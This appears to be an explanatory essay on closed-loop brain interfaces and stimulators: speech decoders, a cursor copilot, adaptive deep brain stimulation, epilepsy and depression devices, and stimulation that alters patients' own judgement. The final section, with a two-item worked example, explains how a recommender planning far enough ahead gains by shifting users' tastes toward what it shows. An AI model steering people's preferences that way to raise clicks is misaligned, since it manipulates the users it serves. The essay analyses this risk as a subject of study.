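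A language model's influence on the output depends partly on what the decoder is designed to identify. *From Neurons to Conversation* warns that when a decoder targets words or meanings, the language model may outweigh the neural evidence, while decoders that target sounds and mouth movements are more vulnerable to noise and drift. It recommends treating labels as design choices rather than the truth about what the user meant.

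### A copilot that helps to steer

A copilot acts on a guess about the user's goal while the user is still steering, whereas the methods described so far use the guess mainly to train the decoder or clean up its output. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a copilot for an interface that needs no surgery. An adaptive decoder turns signals from scalp electrodes into movement commands, while the copilot infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it.

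Johannes Lee and colleagues tested the system on three healthy people and one person with a spinal cord injury. Participants moved a cursor to targets and used a robotic arm to move four blocks. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that the copilot made the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at reaching targets and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed participant could not do the block task without the copilot and succeeded 93 percent of the time with it.

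The 3.9-fold improvement, equivalent to reaching 39 targets instead of 10 in the same time, may combine two kinds of help. The copilot could have worked out which target the paralysed participant wanted, or steadied a cursor that was already going the right way. To separate these effects, researchers could give the copilot scrambled brain signals and count how many targets it still reached. They could also give it the correct target and measure how much faster it became. In the block task, a copilot choosing blocks and destinations at random would rarely succeed, so the 93 percent success rate suggests that the participant's signals selected the goals, unless the software already had each block's destination.

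Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), says that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. He adds that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The choice of tasks matters for his claim about control, because a copilot takes no control from the user when it guesses the goal correctly, and goals are easiest to guess when there are few of them.

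### When the guess is wrong

Suppose that a woman who keeps a goat uses a speech interface and tries to say "I need to find my goat". The language model considers "coat" 19 times as likely. To combine this with the brain signal $y$, the software multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{goat}\mid y)}{P(\text{coat}\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid\text{goat})}{P(y\mid\text{coat})}\times\frac{P(\text{goat})}{P(\text{coat})}$$

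Suppose the signal averages 1 for "goat" and −1 for "coat", with noise of variance 1 in both cases. If the woman produces a signal of 1, it favours "goat" by 7.4 to 1. The prior odds favour "coat" by 19 to 1, so the software prints "coat".

The decoder then uses "coat" as the label for that signal. With a learning rate of 0.25, its estimate of the average "coat" signal moves a quarter of the way from −1 to 1, which brings it to −0.5. The next time the user tries to say "goat", the same signal is harder to distinguish from "coat".

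| Wrong labels so far | Estimated "coat" signal | Signal's odds for "goat" | Probability of "goat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 7.4 to 1 | 28% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 3.1 to 1 | 14% |
| 2 | −0.125 | 1.9 to 1 | 9% |

If this continues, the probability falls towards 5 percent, which is the language model's estimate without any brain signal. Weighting labels by their probability would make the first update smaller, but the wrong label's probability rises with each mistake, so weighting protects less each time. Whenever she actually says "coat", the estimate moves back towards −1. The risk is therefore greatest for people who often need words to which the language model assigns a low probability.

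Enough evidence can lead a decoder to a target it considers unlikely, but not to one it has excluded. If a copilot considers only the icons on the screen and the user wants a blank spot between them, it gives that spot a probability of zero, which no brain signal can raise. Suppose the spot is 30 degrees above the direction of the nearest icon. The software labels the attempt as a movement towards the icon, and if each refit closes a quarter of the gap, the same effort sends the cursor 22.5 degrees above the icon next time and then about 17. The cursor's path now seems to confirm that the user wanted the icon. Wilson and colleagues' grid avoids this because every square is a possible target and all start out equally likely. They mention that designers could add letter frequencies for typing, but they left them out to keep the method general. Letter frequencies would probably make labels more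 accurate on average but make an unusual surname harder to spell. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists environments with unknown targets as a topic for future research on copilots.

### Undo, confirm or switch off

The woman could delete "coat" and try again, but if the software only removes the word from the screen, the wrong label stays in the training data. If it also discards the label, the estimate stays at −1, and if she can then pick "goat" from a list, the software gains a correct label. A system that assumes uncorrected words are right will still train on any mistakes she was too tired to fix. Asking her to confirm every word would give more accurate labels but slow her speech.

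A user steering a cursor has many chances to correct a mistake before the software settles on a label, but a decoded word appears all at once. The user may also have to send the correction through the same unreliable decoder. The man in the month-long test could speak and move his head, so he could object in other ways. Some people with advanced ALS have no other way to object, so they need an undo command that the decoder rarely misreads.

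The evidence that people will use such controls is mostly indirect. Wilson and colleagues' explanation of their results depends on users correcting the cursor as they go, which is a kind of continuous undo. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* offers some evidence about switching the aid off. It reports that users preferred to have more control, even though highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control by brain signals. This suggests some people would accept worse performance to do more themselves, but it doesn't show how often users would notice a plausible wrong word or bother to delete it.

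### Overriding an aim and changing it

When the decoder prints "coat", it overrides the woman's aim, but she still wants to say "goat". After enough failures she may switch to "the animal", which it decodes correctly. She has then adapted her behaviour to the decoder, but she is still trying to talk about the goat. Her aim would change only if she came to want something else, for example if she lost interest in mentioning the goat.

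Researchers could tell these apart by switching off the language model for a session, or by letting her answer through a separate channel such as an eye-controlled spelling board. If she goes straight back to "goat", her aim hasn't changed. If she keeps avoiding the word, that could be habit, so they would also have to ask her what she wants to say. Target times and success rates, the main results in the cursor and copilot studies, can't show whether her aim has changed because they are measured against an assumed goal.

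The decoder's own log doesn't help either, because it records the software's guesses rather than her intentions. It shows a request for her coat every time, so an engineer who scored the decoder against the log would find no errors.

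## Brain stimulators that respond to brain activity

Deep brain stimulation sends current into the brain, whereas a decoder only reads signals from it. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus, two structures that help control movement. Conventional devices deliver the same current all day, but symptoms vary as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. A current that suits a patient shortly before a dose may be too strong after it and contribute to dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that overtreatment can cause.

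Adaptive devices adjust the current in response to the patient's brain activity. Most use the beta rhythm, electrical activity that repeats about 13 to 30 times a second, as a proxy for symptoms. This rhythm is usually strong when patients are slow and stiff, and it weakens when medication or stimulation takes effect.

### How a rhythm sets the current

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in ADAPT-PD, the first large trial of adaptive stimulation at home. The electrodes that deliver the current also record the rhythm. The device calculates the rhythm's power in a narrow band around the patient's strongest peak and compares it with one or two thresholds.

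With a single threshold, the current climbs to an upper limit within a quarter of a second when the power stays above the threshold, and drops to a lower limit when the power stays below it. The aim is to cut short long bursts of beta activity. The dual-threshold mode is slower and follows the medication cycle. If $b$ is the beta power and $A$ the current, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\begin{cases}+r_{\text{up}} & \text{if } b>\theta_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{if } \theta_{\text{low}}\le b\le\theta_{\text{high}}\\ -r_{\text{down}} & \text{if } b<\theta_{\text{low}}\end{cases}$$

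and the current stops changing when it reaches either limit. The default ramp times were 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down.

Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, used faster ramps for a man whose constant current had been 2.8 milliamps. They let the current vary between 2.2 and 2.9 milliamps, rising by 0.05 milliamps per second and falling at half that rate, so it could go from the lower limit to the upper in 14 seconds and back in 28. The current averaged 2.3 milliamps at night, when his beta rhythm was weaker, and 2.6 during the day.

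Clinicians choose all of these numbers. In ADAPT-PD they set up the dual-threshold mode as follows.

| Setting | How clinicians chose it |
|---|---|
| Upper current limit | Highest safe current that controlled symptoms with few side effects, tested off medication |
| Lower current limit | Lowest constant current that still controlled symptoms, tested on medication |
| Upper beta threshold | Average beta power over 30 seconds at the lower current limit, off medication |
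| Lower beta threshold | Average beta power over 30 seconds at the upper current limit, off medication |
| Ramp times | Defaults, adjustable from 1 to 10 minutes in each direction |

These devices adjust the current but, unlike a decoder that refits itself, they do not learn. Unless someone reprogrammed them, they would respond to the same beta recording in the same way next month as they do today. Learning in this loop happens more slowly, in the clinician who changes the settings after each visit and possibly in the patient's brain.

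### What the trials found

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. According to Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview*, a document from the device's manufacturer, 57 of them had a usable signal and 45 went on to the evaluation. Thirty could use both adaptive modes and spent about a month on each, in random order. The other 15 used only one. Afterwards 44 of the 45 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for a follow-up of about ten months. That is 98 percent of the people for whom clinicians had found acceptable settings, but 65 percent of those who enrolled. (Many of the others left because they did not meet the screening criteria.)

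The main outcome was how many hours a day patients recorded in a diary as having well-controlled symptoms without troublesome dyskinesia. The trial would succeed if at least half of the participants lost no more than a set amount of this time compared with constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91 percent met the goal in dual-threshold mode and 79 percent in single-threshold mode. Those figures use a limit of two hours a day, which the researchers added after the fact, so a patient who lost an hour and fifty minutes every day would still count as a success. An earlier conference report by Bronte-Stewart, in *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, gave 95 and 92 percent, probably because it used the original limit of one standard deviation.

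On average, patients gained 1.3 hours of good time a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 in single-threshold mode, but individual results varied widely. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 people did better and 13 did worse with two thresholds, while 13 did better and 16 did worse with one.

Patients did not know which adaptive mode they were using, but they knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation, and the constant period always came first. Hope, or the extra attention during set-up, could account for some of the gain. Medtronic acknowledges that it cannot conclude adaptive stimulation is superior. Koeglsperger and colleagues add that patients were nearly as likely to choose an adaptive mode that had given them less good time as one that had given them more. They may have valued something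 the diary missed, such as more predictable days, or simply liked the idea of a device that responds to them.

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, programmed the commercial dual-threshold version for eight patients. The patients answered questionnaires at home during about two weeks each on constant and adaptive stimulation. Their average well-being score rose from 5.9 to 6.7 (p = 0.007) on adaptive stimulation. Movement ratings showed a weaker trend (p = 0.058), and tremor and dyskinesia did not change. Six of the eight stayed on the adaptive mode. One gave up before programming was complete because the visits seemed too burdensome for the likely benefit. Another went back to constant stimulation because of persistent trouble walking, even though that patient's well-being scores had risen.

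These patients also knew which mode they were using, and they had needed an average of 7.8 programming visits, during which the team sometimes improved other settings. One patient, for example, could return to a standard pulse frequency that had previously caused dyskinesia. To separate the benefit of adaptation from that of careful tuning, researchers would need to spend as many visits tuning constant stimulation.

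### When the signal misleads the device

The first problem Busch and colleagues report was finding a rhythm for the device to follow. In 3 of 16 brain hemispheres, they saw no beta peak while the patient was on medication. In 4, they saw two peaks and had to test which one responded to treatment. A device that tracks the wrong peak may adjust the current in response to activity that has little to do with the symptoms.

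Bad thresholds caused more trouble. At the first follow-up, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres. One patient's thresholds, set from a short recording in the clinic, were too high for daily life, so the current stayed at its minimum while the patient still had symptoms.

Movement can also create electrical artefacts that the software counts as beta power. One patient's current rose during walking, so the team read the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper current limit and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding. The problem is worse with dyskinesia, because the artefacts can raise the current, the higher current can worsen the dyskinesia, and the extra movement produces more artefacts. This loop then drives the current up to its limit just when the patient needs less.

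Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working as the recorded signal changes. Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease*, found that beta power drifted over days in all four of their patients. Suppose that the upper threshold is 200 units and beta power reaches 240 when medication wears off. If the recorded signal later shrinks by 40 percent for reasons unrelated to the symptoms, the reading when medication wears off will be only 144, and the device will not raise the current.

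Somebody has to keep correcting for this. Yao, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) followed two patients for a year in *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease* and recorded 5 adjustments for one and 17 for the other. The rhythm's strength drifted in three of the patients' four hemispheres.

Falciglia and colleagues propose giving clinicians a neural network that forecasts a patient's beta power up to six days ahead. This would add a slowly learning component to the fast, fixed rule. But the network predicts only beta power, not the patient's condition. If software automatically adjusted the thresholds to match rising beta power, the stimulator could stop responding to a rise caused by worsening disease, as if it were harmless drift. The proposal guards against this by retaining the neurologist's assessment.

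### A seizure stopper that works slowly

Responsive neurostimulation treats epilepsy with a device in the skull and electrodes at or near the places where a patient's seizures begin. The device first records without stimulating. Physicians then choose the patterns it should detect, and it delivers a brief burst of pulses whenever one appears. As with the Parkinson's devices, the rule for when to stimulate stays the same until a physician changes it.

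Rao and Rolston (2023) explain in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy* that engineers designed responsive neurostimulation as a "seizure stopper", much like a defibrillator for the heart. *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* (Boddeti, McAfee and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main trial, in which 191 people received the implant. Seizures fell by 37.9 percent in people whose device was stimulating and by 17.3 percent in the rest. The improvement kept growing during later follow-up, although a device that worked like a defibrillator should help almost at once. The median reduction was 44 percent after one year, 53 percent after two and 75 percent after nine.

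The timing of the bursts doesn't fit the original idea well either. Most patients receive hundreds or thousands of bursts a day, mostly between seizures. Rao and Rolston report that recordings seldom show a burst clearly ending a seizure.

Kokkinos and colleagues (2019) looked for other effects in recordings from 11 patients. They defined direct effects as changes within 5 seconds of a burst of stimulation, such as a seizure pattern stopping. Indirect effects were changes at least 27 seconds after one burst and 11 seconds before the next, such as seizures becoming shorter, breaking into fragments or stopping on their own. Patients with indirect effects were much more likely to report less frequent, milder and shorter seizures (p = 0.005, 0.007 and 0.03). Direct effects were not significantly related to any of these outcomes.

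The size of this difference is very uncertain because the study had only 11 patients. Two of the odds ratios were infinite, which happens when some combination, such as improvement without an indirect effect, never occurs in the sample. The comparison is also partly circular, because shorter seizures counted as an indirect effect in the recordings and as a good outcome in the patient's life. The study shows that successful treatment is associated with a lasting change in the seizures themselves, but not what caused that change.

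Khambhati and colleagues looked for a change in the brain between seizures by measuring functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different areas varies together. Rao and Rolston report that the patients who improved most also showed the most reorganisation. Hines and Wu (2023) write in *Epilepsy Networks and Their Surgical Relevance* that the earliest sign was a rise in beta connectivity after about 270 days. *Interictal short-term high-frequency cortical stimulation modulates epileptogenic zone and distributed network* describes a fall in beta connectivity among the best responders. The two accounts may refer to different connections, since Hines and Wu place the beta change within seizure areas and the other paper describes links between those areas.

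Another study that Rao and Rolston discuss found better outcomes in patients who received more of their stimulation during periods of low seizure risk. Rao and Rolston suggest that the brain's own mechanisms of change are more active at those times. Causation could also run the other way, because a patient who is getting better has more low-risk periods and so receives more of the stimulation during them. Randomly assigning patients to stimulation in low-risk or high-risk periods could settle this.

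### Is stimulation retraining the brain?

The slow improvement is the main reason to think that stimulation gradually makes the brain less prone to seizures, but several other processes could produce a similar pattern.

Clinicians keep retuning the device, and at each visit they can raise the charge if the patient hasn't improved enough. *The Neurostimulationist will see you now* (Hadar, Zelmann and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 12 million possible combinations of settings and describes the search for good ones as largely trial and error. Years of searching could yield steady gains even if the brain never reorganised. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more recent study of 324 patients, in which the median reduction reached 82 percent after only three years. Better settings and better electrode placement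 may have shortened the wait, in which case part of the earlier delay came from the clinicians' learning. But the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and better settings could also make the brain reorganise sooner.

Patients who leave the study can also raise the median reduction. Suppose five patients have reductions of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, for a median of 50. If the two who benefited least drop out, the median becomes 70, although nobody has improved. Changes in medication during the long follow-up could add to the measured effect, and because that phase had no comparison group, researchers can't separate their contribution from the stimulator's. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to follow everyone who received an implant, including those who stopped treatment, and compare periods in which neither drugs nor settings changed.

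The surgery itself seems to have a short-term effect. *Advances in epilepsy surgery* reports an early drop in seizures of 25.2 percent in the group without stimulation, compared with 34.2 percent in the group with it. The effect of surgery may help explain gains in the first few months, but it is a poor explanation for gains that continue for years.

The connectivity findings also have other possible explanations. Fan, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Network connectivity predicts effectiveness of responsive neurostimulation in focal epilepsy*, scanned 31 patients before surgery and found that those with higher connectivity later did better, so some brains may be easier to treat from the start. That alone would not explain the changes in connectivity that Khambhati and colleagues found during treatment, but those changes might be an effect of having fewer seizures rather than the cause.

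Stimulation that ignores brain activity gives a similar curve. Hines and Wu report that scheduled stimulation of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, reduced seizures by 41 percent after one year and 69 percent after five. This makes it more likely that repeated stimulation has a slow effect of its own, though retuning and dropout could shape both curves. It also weakens the case that the device has to respond to seizures. Rao and Rolston suggest testing this by setting the device to detect patterns that don't occur when seizures start and seeing whether patients still improve. But the device would then no longer count seizures properly.

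Several kinds of evidence indicate that retraining is probably part of the explanation in epilepsy, but nobody has measured how large a part. The evidence is much weaker for Parkinson's disease. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that constant stimulation helps mainly while it is on, and that nobody has shown that adaptive stimulation has lasting effects beyond that.

### What moves, who decides and what can be undone

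The stimulator's output changes within seconds or minutes, while any reorganisation of the brain takes months. The device follows, because it reacts to whatever the brain does. Clinicians come closest to leading, since they write its rule with the patient's likely response in view. (The comparison with a game is loose, because a brain rhythm has no cost of its own to reduce.)

Clinicians also set the goal by choosing which rhythm or pattern matters, how much current is acceptable and when symptoms count as controlled. Patients influence those choices through their reports, although stimulation can affect their mood and preferences, and so perhaps what they report. In ADAPT-PD, patients had more direct control because they could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their old constant settings.

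A stimulator's old settings are easy to restore. Rao and Rolston call the epilepsy treatment reversible because surgeons can remove the device, but if years of stimulation have reorganised a patient's brain, removing it will not immediately bring back the old connections. Researchers could learn more by switching off stimulation in patients who have done well for years and watching how quickly seizures return, but the risk to those patients makes such a test hard to justify.

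## Stimulation that changes the patient's own judgement

Clinicians tune a brain stimulator partly by asking the patient how each setting feels. This works well for a stiff arm, which a clinician can also examine. It is less reliable when the stimulation affects mood, because it may also change how the patient answers. A better rating can mean that the patient's condition has improved, or that the patient now judges the same condition more favourably.

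### When the setting alters the answer

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight returned, but his movement symptoms left him bedridden. The doctors found no workable setting in between.

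The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-minded but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move fairly well. The doctors judged him competent while the stimulator was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, which meant giving up his capacity to make such decisions later. Mania can't explain the choice, since he made it with the stimulator off. But his disability at the time may have affected how much he valued movement.

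Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When his stimulator's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
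|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which would also spare the battery. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked for a higher voltage because he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that moods should have room to rise and fall. In a 2012 article about the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to. The patient gave in but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

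The current may have influenced his request, or he may simply have remembered how good 4 volts felt. An invented example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose that a patient whose stimulator is set to $s$ volts asks at the next visit for

$$w(s)=1.2+0.7s$$

Starting from 1 volt, the patient asks for 1.9, then about 2.5, then 3.0, and the requests level off at 4. A doctor or learning device that always agreed would end up at 4 volts, though the patient initially wanted only 1.9. If the doctor then returned the patient to 1 volt and asked again, the patient would still ask for 4 if they had only learned what stronger stimulation was like, but would ask for 1.9 if their judgement depended on the stimulation they were receiving.

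Giving patients direct control does not solve the problem. Nautilus also describes a 1986 report of a woman with chronic pain who could adjust her own stimulator. She found the stimulation erotic and used the device for whole days, often at nearly full power. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene and repeatedly set off an irregular heartbeat. She sought help only when her family pressed her to.

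*Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (Mandat, Hurwitz and Honey, 2006) describes two more cases in which families reported the problem. Two people with Parkinson's disease moved much better after surgery and reported no side effects, but their families described harmful hypomanic behaviour (hypomania is a milder form of mania). Neither patient had noticed a change in mood. Readjusting the settings ended the hypomania and kept the improvement in movement. A clinic that relied on the patients' own reports would have considered the original settings a success.

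Doctors, or in the pain case the patient, chose the settings for most of the stimulation in these cases, so it was not closed-loop. The cases show that stimulation can alter judgement, but they can't be used to estimate how often a device that learns from its patient would do so. Doctors are also more likely to write up striking cases than ordinary ones.

### Asking with the device on and off

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D’Sa, 2025) proposes using the fact that most effects of deep brain stimulation fade soon after the current is switched off. It distinguishes two ways in which a stimulator can affect a medical decision. The stimulator can move a patient across the legal threshold for competence, as happened to the man with mania. Or the patient can be competent whether the stimulator is on or off, but choose differently in each state.

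Their example of the latter is a fictional patient, Ruth, whose stimulator helps her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer, and she understands her treatment options whether the device is on or off. With it on, she rejects a demanding operation that might remove the cancer, because the risks and the recovery seem too much to bear. With it off, she feels able to cope with the operation.

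Meier and D'Sa want doctors to offer such patients a second consultation with the device in the opposite state, after waiting up to a few hours for the effects to change. If a patient lacks capacity in one state, doctors should test for it in the other. If a competent patient gives the same answer twice, doctors can follow it. If the answers differ, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed, each with a weakness.

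| Way to settle the disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Follow the answer from the patient's usual device state | The patient's usual state may change later |
| Follow the latest answer | The patient may have spent little time in that state |
| Follow the earliest answer | The patient had the least time to reflect, and the law gives priority to later decisions |
| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state | It takes a lot of time, and the patient still has to judge those reasons in one state or the other |
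| Change the treatment options until both answers agree | The patient may be left with little real choice |

They do not recommend one method for every case. Showing patients their earlier reasons seems the most informative, because Ruth could then reconsider her specific fear about the recovery. But Meier and D'Sa warn that people often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning. People fit both into one coherent story, so the reasons they give may leave out the influence of the stimulation.

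Switching off the current for an afternoon also misses any effect that takes longer to fade, and Meier and D'Sa accept that years of stimulation might make some psychological effects permanent. Patients remember the other state, so it is impossible to restore their earlier outlook completely. But if they remember both states and their judgement still changes from one to the other, missing information is a less likely explanation.

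### Which state should decide?

Illness can distort judgement too, so the answer a patient gives without stimulation is not necessarily the real one. Another of Meier and D'Sa's fictional patients, Margaret, has epilepsy. Without her stimulator, seizures make it hard for her to remember and weigh information, so she can decide properly only with the device on. Someone with severe depression may likewise reject a treatment because no future seems worth having. Meier and D'Sa add that a stimulator can become part of a person's identity over time, so the preferences a patient expresses with the device on may be the authentic ones.

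The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described a harder case to a Dutch newspaper in 2007. One group of settings made a young woman he was treating for OCD very happy without reducing her compulsions. She asked him to leave the settings alone, but he switched the device off, reasoning that his job was to relieve her complaints and not to make her happy.

In his defence, a person can feel happy without her life going well. If her compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends, the current had only changed how she felt about those losses. But if she knew that the device was causing her happiness and that her compulsions were as bad as ever, and still judged her life better with it on, it would be hard to say that she was mistaken.

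Philosophers disagree about when such a change in outlook is a person's own. David DeGrazia, and separately Bublitz and Merkel, hold that it is authentic if the person understands how it came about and identifies with it afterwards. But the stimulation may have altered the judgement the person uses to approve of the change. Others require approval beforehand, though the person doesn't yet know what the new state is like.

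A doctor can sometimes refuse a request without settling this question. Autonomy gives patients the right to refuse treatment, but not the right to every setting they ask for. This distinction supports Synofzik, who declined to add something, more clearly than Denys, who took away something his patient already had and valued.

If a patient can understand the options in only one state, the choice they make in that state should stand. If they can understand the options in both, an answer they still give after considering their reasons from the other state should count for more than a first reaction. Some disagreements will remain, as they will when people who oversee AI systems start judging by new standards.

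### Patients who want less control

Patients' wishes about who should control the device's settings can change too. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked 52 people with Parkinson's disease how much control they wanted over their stimulator's settings. They asked before surgery and again three and six months after it. The researchers expected the desire for control to grow, but it fell, while patients' sense of control over their lives rose.

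The team analysed the interviews of 39 patients who completed all three. The share who gave reasons for leaving the settings entirely to the clinicians rose from 54 to 77 percent. The share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49 to 31 percent. (Many gave reasons for more than one view.)

Many patients explained that they trusted the clinicians' expertise. They may have wanted good settings all along and come to believe that the clinicians would find them. Stimulation could also have directly reduced the wish for control, but the study could not test this because it had no comparison group and patients did not answer the questions with the device both on and off. The changes were unrelated to how much patients' movement had improved. People who gained more control over their lives tended to want less control of the device, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.31, which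 accounts for about a tenth of the variation).

Some patients also changed what they meant by control. Before surgery, several said that being able to switch the device on and off amounted to no control, but by the end of the study they said it gave them primary control. This change makes the ratings harder to compare. A patient who wanted only the switch might have rated their desired control low at first and higher later, in which case the real fall in desired control was larger than the recorded one.

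### Closed-loop stimulation for mood

A closed-loop device for depression needs a signal that tracks how the patient feels, whereas the adaptive devices for Parkinson's disease follow a rhythm linked to movement. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a device built for a 36-year-old woman whom drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped. For ten days, temporary electrodes recorded her brain activity while she rated her symptoms 335 times. Software sorted the ratings into periods of high and low symptoms, using the grouping that best matched an established depression scale. Fast electrical activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished the two.

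They then implanted a device that delivers a six-second burst to another region, in the reward pathway, when this activity crosses a threshold. The patient's own ratings therefore helped define the state that the device is meant to end. She also preferred one stimulation site, which she found pleasurable and energising. The researchers chose the threshold and the strength of the current, and capped the bursts at 300 a day because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep. The device reached the cap on 81 percent of days.

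This device stimulates only when it detects activity associated with her worse periods. It has no target level of happiness, so it would not keep raising the current if she asked to feel a little happier. The researchers made the bursts too weak for her to notice so that they would not interrupt her day, but this means she can't tell by feel whether a change in her mood followed a burst.

Her score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days of starting treatment and later dropped below 10, which counts as remission. BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* quotes her as saying "it was like my lens of the world changed" and that she had returned to her best self. Either relief from depression or a change in how she judged herself could explain these words. Her ratings from the first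 ten days are useful here because she made them before the long-term treatment began.

Researchers also disagree about what a mood device should aim for. Helen Mayberg, a pioneer of deep brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" by removing psychological pain, and that the rest is up to them. Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the reward system, considers the inability to feel pleasure the central symptom. A device built on Mayberg's view could stop stimulating when a signal of pain subsided, while one built on Schläpfer's might also need a signal of pleasure. Whoever chooses between these designs sets part of the patient's target mood before the patient has rated anything.

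The woman took part in a trial at the University of California, San Francisco. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, lists six participants. Scangos and colleagues point out that testing whether the treatment works would take a large enough randomised trial in which neither patients nor clinicians know who is receiving it. Such a comparison matters because patients can also respond to sham stimulation. Krystal and colleagues summarise two randomised trials of constant stimulation in which 20 percent of treated patients responded, against 14 and 17 percent of those who received sham stimulation.

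The same university is recruiting ten people with bipolar depression for a similar trial, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. These patients are already prone to mania or hypomania. A detector trained only to tell more depression from less might classify hypomania as a good state. It would then withhold stimulation, which is probably safer than continuing it, but it would not alert anyone to the hypomania.

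A team at Zhejiang University in China unveiled a more automated system, DeepAxtiv, in November 2026. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), it selects a stimulation site for each patient, converts brain activity into indicators of symptoms and adjusts the settings. All six patients responded within one to eight weeks, and five reached remission. There was no control group, and the team did not disclose which depression scale it used or how it defined remission. In 邹's *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (2026), Zhang Hongjian, an associate professor, wants the team to test separately what site selection, symptom sensing and automatic tuning each contribute.

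One DeepAxtiv patient's symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation stopped and eased when it resumed. This suggests that the stimulation was helping her, but no blinding was reported, so she may have known when it was off. Stopping and restarting stimulation could also show whether a patient's preferences depend on it. But Meier and D'Sa caution that this is less suitable for psychiatric patients, because switching off the device may cause extreme distress or endanger them or others. Doctors may therefore have to rely more on relatives' observations and on what patients said they wanted before treatment, even though some of those patients were severely depressed at the time.

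## How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender feed learns from people whose judgement it may have changed. Tastes can drift without any part of the system gaining from it. People come to like what they see, the software retrains on their new clicks, and it shows them more of the same. In other cases, the system has an incentive to change tastes because users with different tastes would click more. A training method that counts clicks far enough into the future will then favour recommendations that produce such users.

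### Two items and twenty showings

Suppose a feed has two items to show. A user clicks B with probability 0.6, however often they see it. They click A with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing of A closes a tenth of the gap between that probability and 1. After $n$ showings it is

$$p_A(n)=1-0.6\times0.9^{n}$$

A system that maximises the next click shows B, and over 20 showings it gets 12 clicks on average. Showing A every time would get

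$$\sum_{n=0}^{19}p_A(n)=20-0.6\times\frac{1-0.9^{20}}{0.1}\approx14.7$$

So a system that plans 20 steps ahead shows A, and by the end the user clicks it with probability 0.93. A gets fewer clicks than B would on the first four showings and more on all the rest. B would still be the better choice if the system were planning for nine showings or fewer.

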